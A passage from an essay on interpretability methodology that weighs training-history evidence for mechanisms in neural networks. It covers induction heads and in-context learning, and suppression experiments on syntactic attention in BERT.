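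A historical requirement could be defended on the same grounds. Perhaps explanations whose parts formed as distinct units during training better predict what a network does on new inputs, or how it changes with more training. Researchers could check this, but for new inputs they would do so by running the final network, so evidence from that network would still decide whether the requirement was a good one. Adding a requirement isn't suspicious in itself, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every method of explanation brings theoretical commitments. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that a network stores concepts as directions in its activations and uses only a few at a time. But a researcher who picks one of several true explanations because of its history should present this as a choice of requirement, not as a discovery that the others were false.

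### How much a developmental sign is worth

Where the candidates are real rivals, Bayes' rule says how far a fact about training should move us between them. In terms of odds, it is

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the sign under A ÷ probability of the sign under B).

Suppose two circuits, A and B, both fit what we have observed so far of a final network, and we consider them equally likely. In circuit A, a certain attention head supplies information that the behaviour needs, while circuit B doesn't use this head. The training history shows that the head took on its final form shortly before the behaviour appeared. If A is right, we expect this with probability 0.9. If B is right, it could still happen by coincidence, because many heads change at about that time, so we put the probability at 0.3. This observation multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, from even to 3 to 1 in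 favour of A, a probability of 75%.

The sign might instead be a sudden drop in the loss when the behaviour appears. Any circuit that produced the behaviour would probably cause such a drop, so we might give the drop a probability of 0.9 under both candidates. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay even, however striking the drop looks on a graph.

| Probability under A | Probability under B | Odds (A to B) if the sign appears | Odds (A to B) if it doesn't |
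|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 to 1 | 7 to 9 |

The last row has the same ratio as the first, although the sign is unlikely under either candidate. The two rows differ in how much we learn if the sign is absent. In the first row, a missing sign is stronger evidence against A than its presence would be for A, so a researcher who looks only for confirmation misses the most informative result.

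Odds of 3 to 1 are modest. Starting from even odds, you need three independent signs of this strength to reach 20 to 1, and signs from one training run are seldom independent. If two heads change at the same moment because the whole network is changing, they should count as one sign. Evidence from the final network can also outweigh the history. An ablation result nine times more likely under B would turn 3 to 1 for A into 3 to 1 for B, and a result that is impossible under A would rule out A, whatever the history. The accidental twin is an example of this in Bayesian terms, because once tests on the weights have settled which mechanism the network contains, the checkpoints can't change the odds.

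The result also depends on the input numbers. The even starting odds are an assumption, and the order in which networks usually learn things might be a reason to change them. The 0.3 is the easiest figure to neglect. To estimate it, researchers would need to train networks known to use B and count how often the head changes at the same time anyway. If the true figure were 0.6, the odds would reach only 3 to 2.

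It also matters when researchers choose the probabilities, because someone who has already seen the sign can easily decide that A made it 90% likely. According to Barez et al., in nearly all studies that link internal changes to later behaviour, researchers first analysed the finished mechanism and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. They could instead write down both probabilities before they open the checkpoints, much as He et al. registered each claim and its expected cost before their first live test.

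## Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning

The best-known attempt to learn about a mechanism from training history concerns induction heads. Early in training, language models suddenly get much better at in-context learning, which means using material in the prompt to improve their predictions without changing their weights. Induction heads form in the same short period. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this coincidence and several other kinds of evidence to argue that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. Other researchers have since intervened on induction heads both during and after training, so we can check how good the coincidence was as evidence.

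### How two heads copy a token

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. In the text "blue door opened ; blue", where each word or mark is one token, the induction head should predict "door".

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can see, and gives more weight to the closest matches. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. Position 2, which holds "door", then also records that "blue" came before. In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 5 represents "blue", and its keys are built from what the previous-token head wrote. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends to that position and copies "door" towards the output.

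A standard one-layer transformer can't do this. As Olsson and colleagues explain, a single head computes its attention from the current token and the token it might attend to. The key at "door" can't reflect the word before it unless a head in an earlier layer has written information about that word there.

A second circuit can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the earlier head finds the previous "blue" and copies its position, and that the later head shifts this position forward by one to find "door". Both circuits attend to the same place and copy the same token, so testing the behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

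### Scoring the heads and the behaviour

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on random text. The prefix-matching score takes s random tokens, repeats them in the same order, and measures how much attention a head pays to the place where the copied token sits:

score = (1/s) × the sum, over positions i from s + 1 to 2s, of the attention from position i to position i − s + 1.

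When the four tokens K R T M are repeated, the second K is at position 5, and the head should attend from there to position 2, which holds R. If the head's attention weights on the correct tokens are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 when it attends from positions 5 to 8, its score is their average, 0.8. The score measures only where a head attends, so the definition also requires that the head raise the probability of the token it attends to.

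To measure the behaviour, researchers use the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss on one token is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats. Later tokens are usually easier to predict, so the score is negative, and researchers normally quote it without the minus sign. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5.

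Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss-based score because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they accepted that it doesn't isolate any particular ability. Much of the later disagreement comes from their choice of score.

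### The founding case

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, one run each, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In the models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats in both small and large models, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, which covers perhaps 1–2% of a large model's training.

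The change was large enough to show in the overall loss as a bump where the flattening curve briefly steepened. The one-layer model had no bump and never formed induction heads, and its in-context learning score never improved much.

Olsson and colleagues found no mundane explanation in the training schedule, since neither the learning rate nor any other setting changed in that window. Some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same transition, but all the other models were trained on the same tokens in the same order.

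"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also examines which predictions changed, using the opening of *Harry Potter*. After the transition, models were much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that comes up several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. I find this example more informative than the jump. Almost any mechanism for in-context learning would improve the score, but the mistake about Mrs Potter is the kind that copying produces.

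The argument that induction heads account for in-context learning in general, and not just copying, rests partly on examples of individual heads. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 also attended to the matching word in a translation of the same sentence. When the task was to sort lines such as "blue pear" and "April frog" into categories, another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These heads suggest that induction can work on similar meanings as well as identical tokens, but a few examples can't show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

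### The smeared-key experiment

To go beyond coincidence, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. They gave each head h a trainable number α and changed the key at each position j to

new key at j = σ(α) × (old key at j) + (1 − σ(α)) × (old key at j − 1),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If σ(α) is close to 1, the head works normally. If it is close to 0, the key at "door" is simply the key for "blue", so one head can find the right position without help from an earlier layer.

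If induction heads were the main mechanism, one-layer models should now go through the transition, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If they were one of several mechanisms, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first prediction. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it sooner than before.

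The one-layer result also bears on a rival account, in which the transition is the point where models learn to combine layers and so gain many new mechanisms at once. The jump happened even though a one-layer model has no other layer to combine with. Deeper models could still gain other mechanisms in the same window, and the smeared keys also help any head that uses information about the preceding token, whether or not it does induction. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and they considered the experiment weak evidence about large models.

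### What Olsson and colleagues thought could be wrong

They are unusually frank about alternative explanations. One is that the ability to combine layers could cause both induction heads and other sources of in-context learning. They also note that they had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising.

They also point out that a constant score doesn't imply a constant mechanism. The score is the gap between two losses, and one of them, the loss at token 50, keeps falling during training. Keeping the gap at 0.4 nats is probably harder when that loss is lower, so the model may need new mechanisms just to keep the score level.

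Olsson et al. used ablation to test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models. In models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the transition to the end of training. They did not ablate the full-scale models, because removing each head in turn at every checkpoint would have taken too much compute. They rated the evidence for the claim as strong and causal in the small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational in the large ones. They also thought the argument was more solid at the transition than at the end of training.

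### Why the change is abrupt

The coincidence was striking partly because the change was so abrupt. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) worked out where the abruptness comes from. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. Each sequence showed two characters, each followed by its label, then repeated one of the characters for the model to label. Labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so the model had to get the answer from the context. Accuracy first reached a plateau at 50%, with the model guessing between the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

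To find the parts responsible, they used clamping, which means overwriting chosen activations throughout training while the rest of the network learns. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start barely changed the transition. Supplying the first layer's full output shortened it to about 75,000 training steps, from 200,000. When they supplied everything except the final copying step, the loss fell smoothly from the start, with no plateau.

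They concluded that three sub-circuits have to combine. One carries information forward from the previous token, one matches the query to the right key, and one copies the label to the output. Researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy and had concentrated on matching.

A simplified version of their toy model shows why interdependent parts produce a jump. Suppose the network's output is a × b × c, where each letter is the strength of one sub-circuit, the right output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training then changes a at the rate

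(1 − abc) × bc.

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because a has little effect on the output while b and c are weak. If we clamp b and c at 1, the rate is 0.9, about ninety times as high, and a approaches its final value along a smooth curve. Without clamping, the three grow very slowly until they are strong enough to speed each other up, and then the loss falls quickly.

Abruptness is poor evidence for induction heads in particular, because any mechanism whose parts are useless on their own should appear abruptly. The date of a transition is also hard to interpret by itself. In the same experiments, adding more classes of character slowed the matching sub-circuit, and adding more labels slowed the copying one. Both changes delayed the transition, and an ordinary loss curve wouldn't show which sub-circuit caused the delay.

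Singh and colleagues also found that several heads in the second layer became induction heads, with a good deal of redundancy among them. Removing the strongest head reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, even though that head could reach 98% on its own. Removing heads one at a time, a natural first test on a finished model, can therefore make a whole group of working heads look unimportant.

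### A proof for a smaller model

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified the setup further, enough to prove what training does. Their transformer has two layers with one head each and learns to label the last item in a list of item–label pairs. If the weights start at zero and the data has no preferred direction, training changes the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. Each has an interpretable meaning, such as "attend to the previous position".

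In experiments, only three of the 19 became large, and together they make up an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches, and the third sends that label to the output. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero throughout training, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so no other structure has to form first in this model.

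Under some further assumptions about the inputs, the three also appear in a fixed order. The output step comes first, because even an untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the context, and that average contains a little of the right label. Matching comes second. Attention to the previous position comes last, although the rest of the circuit seems to depend on it. A researcher with only the checkpoints might easily have expected the reverse order and ruled out the correct circuit because attention to the previous position appeared late.

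With N pairs in the context, the time until the whole head has formed grows roughly in proportion to N². These results come from a task where induction is the only thing worth learning, so they can't show that induction heads form independently of other mechanisms in a language model, or what else the heads make possible there.

### Predicting when induction heads form

In language models, the date of the transition turns out to depend heavily on how researchers set up training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (how many text sequences the model sees before each update of its weights) and the context size C (how many tokens are in each sequence). They fitted this formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form:

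tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

For a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives a date of about 46 million tokens with a batch of 16 sequences and about 407 million with a batch of 512. The larger batch needs more text but fewer updates, around 780 instead of 2,800. Predicted and observed dates correlated at 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size to the formula didn't significantly improve it.

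If model size hardly matters, as the formula suggests, models trained with similar settings should form induction heads at about the same time. Olsson and colleagues' models also mostly saw the same text in the same order. Finding the same window in 34 models is therefore much weaker evidence than 34 independent confirmations would be. The agreement within each model between the induction heads and the in-context learning score is still evidence of a connection.

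Aoyama and colleagues also tested which properties of the data make induction heads form. The two that mattered most were how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it again. The heads did not form below a certain combination of the two. Reliability mattered more than frequency, which makes sense if training strengthens these heads because copying lowers the loss. The researchers did not measure few-shot learning in these experiments, and they left open whether models that form induction heads earlier end up with different in-context abilities.

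### Heads that carry the task

The most serious challenge to the original claim came from a different kind of head. Earlier work had found that certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the task is "give the capital", and the model can't copy the answer, Cairo, because it isn't in the prompt. Researchers can extract a function vector and add it to a model's activations to make the model do the task without any examples.

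Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task. Finally, they inserted the recorded output and measured how far it restored the right answer. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by this score did not overlap with the top 2% of induction heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two scores were correlated.

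This correlation can make an ablation study misleading. Yin and Steinhardt found, as earlier studies had, that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. But when they removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, the damage in models above a billion parameters was about the same as for random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy sharply. The gap between the two kinds of heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

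In models above 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads damaged the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Olsson and colleagues were therefore partly right, but their score and few-shot accuracy measure different abilities.

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector scores began rising steadily at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually for the rest of training. Judging by timing alone, induction heads could have started few-shot learning, but the ablations at the end of training show that they can't be credited with it in the finished model.

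Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They offer two conjectures:

- Induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, which replace them because they work better. This fits the one-way change, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.
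- Function-vector heads do induction and something else as well, so their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more jobs. The trouble here is that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the first. Its stronger version is that models need induction heads as a stepping stone. Ordinary checkpoints can't settle that, because they don't show what would happen if the induction heads didn't form.

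### Suppressing the transition, and encouraging it

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to running that experiment. They trained two one-billion-parameter models with the same settings as Pythia, one of them normally. For the other, they left out of the loss every token that completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text, since an induction head could have predicted it. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss, and with them most of the reward for copying.

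| | Normal model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with a prefix-matching score that ever exceeded 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks that need more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example in the prompt has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model, with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out, repeated random tokens almost as well as the normal model (93.5%), so the effect came from which tokens Şahin and colleagues left out, not from how many.

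The masked model had no sudden rise in prefix matching, and its in-context learning score got worse during training. But its few-shot accuracy, measured with the right answer kept out of the examples, began to rise at about the same time as the normal model's. Function-vector heads still formed, and the few-shot tasks still depended on them. When the researchers recalculated the in-context learning score using only texts where copying couldn't predict the 50th or the 500th token, the normal model had no jump either. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw was probably mostly the model learning to copy.

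This is strong evidence that a few-shot ability can develop without the transition, but masking weakened induction heads without removing all of them, so the remaining ones could still have helped the ability develop. Both models did poorly on many of the tasks, and more demanding kinds of in-context learning may develop differently. The main comparison used one random seed, although two further seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

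Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They added short copying exercises, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20, to the early training of models of up to a billion parameters. This reliably increased induction-head activity, but few-shot performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed. On simpler function-style tasks, the largest model did best without the exercises.

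They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads, and the largest relative drop was in the models trained only on natural text. So the models with stronger signs of induction depended on those heads less, perhaps because the exercises had spread the same job over more heads. Some of the drop may also come from the overlap that Yin and Steinhardt found between induction heads and function-vector heads. Either way, we can tell from a rising induction score in the checkpoints that a structure is forming, but not how much the model will rely on it.

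### What changes after the jump

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows one in-context learning ability that develops long after 5 billion tokens, so the early transition may not be a good guide to the final model. The prompts define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many, and then show some combinations. A model that sees "big one zud = zud-or-um" might be asked for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", but copying the endings from the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

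They tracked which part of the prompt controlled the answer by blocking the model's attention to one part at a time. In early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, blocking the ending in the closest example had the larger effect. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested value ("many") became more important. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the right form unaided at about 3.6 trillion. These changes came after hundreds of times more tokens than the window in Olsson and colleagues' models. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows how much can change after copying is in place. The changes came in the same order in most of the other training runs whose models learned the task.

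Yang and colleagues also tested whether the earlier copying behaviour was hiding the new ability. In a smaller model, they penalised the heads that favoured the copied answer until they almost ignored it, but the model still couldn't produce the right form. They concluded that suppressing copying doesn't uncover the ability to combine definitions, which has to be built by training.

Induction heads still help finished models recall sequences in order. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them. Several models assigned the highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list. Removing 100 induction heads greatly reduced this preference, while removing random heads usually increased it. In the two models that could learn to repeat lists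 of letters from examples, removing induction heads also hurt performance on that task more than removing random heads did. The Llama model, however, barely showed the preference for the next word even before any heads were removed.

### What would settle the question

The timing supported the claim that induction heads are largely responsible when models acquire the ability to copy from context, and that the loss-based score jumps because copying helps with so much ordinary text. The smeared-key experiment and the small-model ablations also supported this claim in 2022, and masking the copyable tokens has since supported it at a billion parameters. The timing didn't support the broader hypothesis that induction heads perform most in-context learning in a large model at the end of training, and for few-shot learning the evidence now points against that hypothesis.

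It is less clear whether induction heads help function-vector heads to form. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to test this. The most useful version would clamp the heads that normally change from induction heads to function-vector heads, so that they could never attend in the induction pattern, and leave the rest of the model free to learn. If function-vector heads then formed late or not at all, the stepping-stone account would gain a lot of support. If other heads became function-vector heads on time, the earlier induction scores would look like a by-product of the original heads' position in the network and the information that reaches them. The experiment would need several seeds and a check that the clamping hadn't damaged the heads in some other way.

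Another test would be to shift the transition to a different point in training and check whether few-shot accuracy shifts with it. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues can be used to plan the shift, but changing the batch size to produce it would also change when other structures form. Changing how reliably pairs of tokens repeat would be more specific to copying. If few-shot accuracy still began to rise at the original point, the fact that it starts rising at about the same time as induction heads form in the Pythia models would probably be a coincidence or the result of a shared cause.

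For the largest models, someone also has to run the ablations that Olsson and colleagues couldn't, at closely spaced checkpoints and with function-vector heads separated from induction heads. The transition comes so early in training that few public models have checkpoints that allow this. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, by which time the induction heads have probably already formed.

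## Changing the course of training to test a claimed mechanism

Checkpoints show the order of changes during training, but one change can regularly precede another because both have the same cause. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, yet it rose just as early in the model that Şahin and colleagues trained with little reward for copying. To find out whether one change depends on another, researchers have to interfere with training, as the smeared-key and clamping experiments did for induction heads. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did the same for a claimed mechanism of grammar in BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Saphra, a co-author, applied her scheme for evidence to this study of grammatical attention heads.

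### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. In grammar, a word's parent is the word it depends on. In "the bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" modifies "nests", so its parent is "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds", so its parent is "builds". Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one such relation, such as the one between a verb and its object.

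To measure this, Chen and colleagues picked the best head for each type of relation. For every word, they found the other word that the head linked to it most strongly, in either direction, and checked whether that was the word's parent. The share of correct answers is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS). They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

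Earlier researchers had found these heads in finished models and shown that pruning them did more damage than pruning other heads. But when Chen and colleagues compared 25 finished BERT models trained from different random seeds, UAS did not correlate significantly with either the BLiMP score or the loss.

They then followed three training runs. UAS jumped at about 20,000 steps, during a steep fall in the loss, and then levelled off. The BLiMP score jumped just afterwards. To date each jump, they looked for the step t at which a score f accelerated most, which is the step with the largest value of

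[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

Suppose Δ is 5,000 steps and a score goes from 0.20 at step 15,000 to 0.22 at step 20,000 and 0.45 at step 25,000. The value at step 20,000 is then the later gain minus the earlier one, 0.23 − 0.02 = 0.21. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced their accuracy scores with continuous measures, so counting answers as either right or wrong did not cause them.

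### Suppressing and promoting the structure

For the intervention, Chen and colleagues changed what BERT was trained to minimise:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (total attention between grammatically linked words).

For each linked pair, they took the strongest attention in any head from one word to the other and added the strongest attention in the opposite direction. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three models for each setting. In the table, GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned each model.

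| | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 | BLiMP at 100,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 | GLUE at 100,000 | GLUE at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% | 59% | 63% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% | 69% | 73% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% | 74% | 75% |

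Suppression prevented the jump in syntactic attention, and the jump in grammar did not happen either. Promotion made both jumps happen earlier. This is much better evidence that grammar depends on syntactic attention than the order of events in normal training. The size of the effect is less certain, because the BLiMP scores of the normal and suppressed models have standard errors of two to five percentage points. The suppressed models still scored above 50%, which is chance on BLiMP, so they had learned some grammar in another way.

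The intervention's result is compatible with the comparison of 25 finished models because the intervention tested what happens when a model has very little syntactic attention. The comparison tested whether slightly more of it goes with slightly better grammar among models that all have plenty. In the models where Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention, grammar jumped before UAS had finished rising, which suggests that syntactic attention only has to pass some threshold. If all 25 finished models had passed it, we would expect no correlation.

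Promotion also made the loss and the GLUE scores much worse. This doesn't show that syntactic attention is harmful in itself, because the reward pushes the model to attend to grammatical neighbours even where doing so makes its predictions worse.

### Why brief suppression helped

The models suppressed for only 3,000 steps had a slightly lower loss than normal ones at 100,000 steps (1.75 versus 1.77). Their jump in syntactic attention was also earlier and larger. The advantage in loss had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

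Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to competition between two strategies. When they suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the loss dropped sharply at about 6,000 steps, long before the drop in normal training. At that point the models were getting better at using long contexts, and their attention depended less on how close a word was. The researchers suggest that syntactic attention is a simple solution that training finds early and that crowds out this other strategy, so suppressing it briefly gives the other one time to develop.

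The longer the researchers kept up the suppression, the later and smaller the jump in syntactic attention became, until it disappeared. Models did worst on every measure when the researchers lifted the penalty during the drop near 6,000 steps.

The gain from brief suppression also shows a weakness of the method. The researchers lifted the penalty at step 3,000, about 17,000 steps before syntactic attention normally jumps, so the gain can't have come from removing the mature structure. The penalty must have changed something else early in training, perhaps attention to nearby words in general, since a word's grammatical neighbours are often close to it.

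Chen and colleagues accept that their penalty may act on some structure closely tied to syntactic attention. They point out that the jump in grammatical ability followed the jump in syntactic attention wherever they moved it, but that structure might have moved too. A penalty on attention between the same number of unrelated word pairs, at similar distances, would be a useful control. Şahin and colleagues used this kind of control when they trained a model with randomly chosen tokens left out of the loss.

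Making an intervention more thorough can make it less specific. Şahin and colleagues worried that their masked model could still learn to copy from near-identical tokens, such as "National" with and without a space in front. They trained another model that also left these tokens out of the loss, which raised the share of excluded tokens from 31.7% to 52.5%. Copying fell further, but in ordinary few-shot tests this model did worse than the normal one on 17 of the 24 tasks where the two differed significantly. That result alone doesn't show whether the cause was the loss of copying or the loss of so much other training signal.

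### Forked runs

Starting the intervention late can limit its side effects. In a forked run, researchers copy one checkpoint several times and continue training the copies with a single difference. Whatever happened before the fork is the same for all the copies, so it can't explain why they end up different.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used forks to find when the outcome of training becomes fixed. They copied an image classifier at step k and trained both copies to the end on the same data, with the images randomly ordered and altered differently for each. They mixed the weights of the two final networks in different proportions, as Juneja and colleagues later did with BERT, and counted the outcome as stable if every mixture's error was less than two percentage points above the two networks' average error.

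When the researchers forked the networks at the start of training, only the smallest was stable. For the others, some mixtures of the copies did no better than guessing. But ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, became stable after 2,000 of its 63,000 steps, or 3% of training, and VGG-16 after 1.5%. ResNet-50, trained on a larger set of images, took about 20%. Copies forked later have less time to drift apart, so the researchers also tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving every copy the full training time after forking, however late it forked. The results were the same.

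A single pair of forks isn't enough to test a mechanism. If the fork comes early, the order of the data can lead two copies to different solutions even without an intervention. Researchers therefore need several copies in each arm, and the difference between arms has to exceed the differences within them. Even if the outcome is stable, the mechanism may still change, because the stability test compares errors along a line between the networks' weights and doesn't examine what the networks compute.

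Forks can also show that the same change matters at one time and not at another. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), researchers trained image classifiers on blurred images and switched to sharp ones at different points. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, the final error was up to three times as high as normal. Turning the images upside down instead did no lasting damage, so the harm depended on the kind of change. Chen and colleagues used a similar design in their runs with temporary suppression. They found the same pattern whether they compared models 50,000 steps after lifting the penalty or at 100,000 total steps.

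### Changing the training data

Researchers can also change the data and see which solution the network learns, rather than penalise an internal structure. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?". A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". In the training questions this rule always gave the correct answer, so every model handled familiar kinds of sentence perfectly. Only sentences like the one about the unicorn showed whether a model had learned this rule or the correct one.

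The models were also trained to copy statements, and Qin and colleagues varied these statements while keeping the questions the same. With no statements to copy, or with only statements whose extra clauses came at the end, none of the 50 random seeds produced a model with the grammatical rule. With statements that had a clause in the middle, as in the unicorn sentence, most models learned the rule. The difference therefore came from the copying task, in which the model never had to move a verb.

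They also saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and measured how much accuracy on the revealing sentences changed between consecutive checkpoints. In some runs this accuracy settled at either 100% or 0%, which means the model consistently followed one rule. In others it kept swinging, although accuracy on familiar sentences was steady. Swings were common when the statements were a mixture of both kinds or had only about 5 to 20 distinct grammatical structures. When the statements had 50 or more structures and mostly had clauses in the middle, runs reliably settled on the grammatical rule.

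This is one case where watching training reveals something that a test of the final network would miss. If the network is still switching back and forth between rules, the rule in the last checkpoint depends on when the researcher stopped training. The test still identifies that network's behaviour correctly, but an explanation of the behaviour may not hold after a few thousand more training steps.

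The method in *Patterning* makes changes to the data more precise. It starts from a table, χ, of how much each internal quantity responds to a tiny change in the weight of each kind of training example. Researchers then work backwards from the internal change they want:

change in data = χ† × desired internal change,

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that comes closest to the target. In a small language model, re-weighting the data this way sped up or delayed the induction circuit. The calculation strictly holds only for tiny changes, so larger ones need checking by experiment.

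### Predicting behaviour from hundreds of models

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets, varying the number of layers from one to three, the random seed and the amount of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). As in the *Patterning* test case, a nesting rule and a counting rule both fitted the training data. Strings such as "())(" distinguish the two rules, because they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but the second closing bracket has nothing to close.

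Using only strings like those in training, Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the models that did so, 68% had such a head.

Li and colleagues then ablated the heads' attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. As expected, this made models follow the nesting rule less closely if their heads favoured the offending positions on the new strings, but it made models follow the rule more closely if their heads favoured the other positions. Heads of the second type were therefore a reliable sign that a model followed the rule, even though they worked against it. This contrast depends on sorting the heads by how they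 behaved on the new strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by how they behaved on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the rule for both types.

In a repeat of the analysis on 79 models trained on the question task, heads that attended to the main auxiliary verb again predicted the grammatical rule, but ablating them changed the rule's use by less than one percentage point.

An internal pattern may predict which algorithm a network follows without being part of the mechanism. The link between pattern and algorithm comes from comparing many models, and Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who compare networks across random seeds treat whatever is specific to one network as noise. Explaining a particular network requires those specifics.

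Whether a network uses a structure can also depend on the input. The bracket ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but had large effects on new strings. 18 of the 30 single-layer models trained without weight decay judged new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, where it gives many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training.

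### Needed for learning, or used at the end

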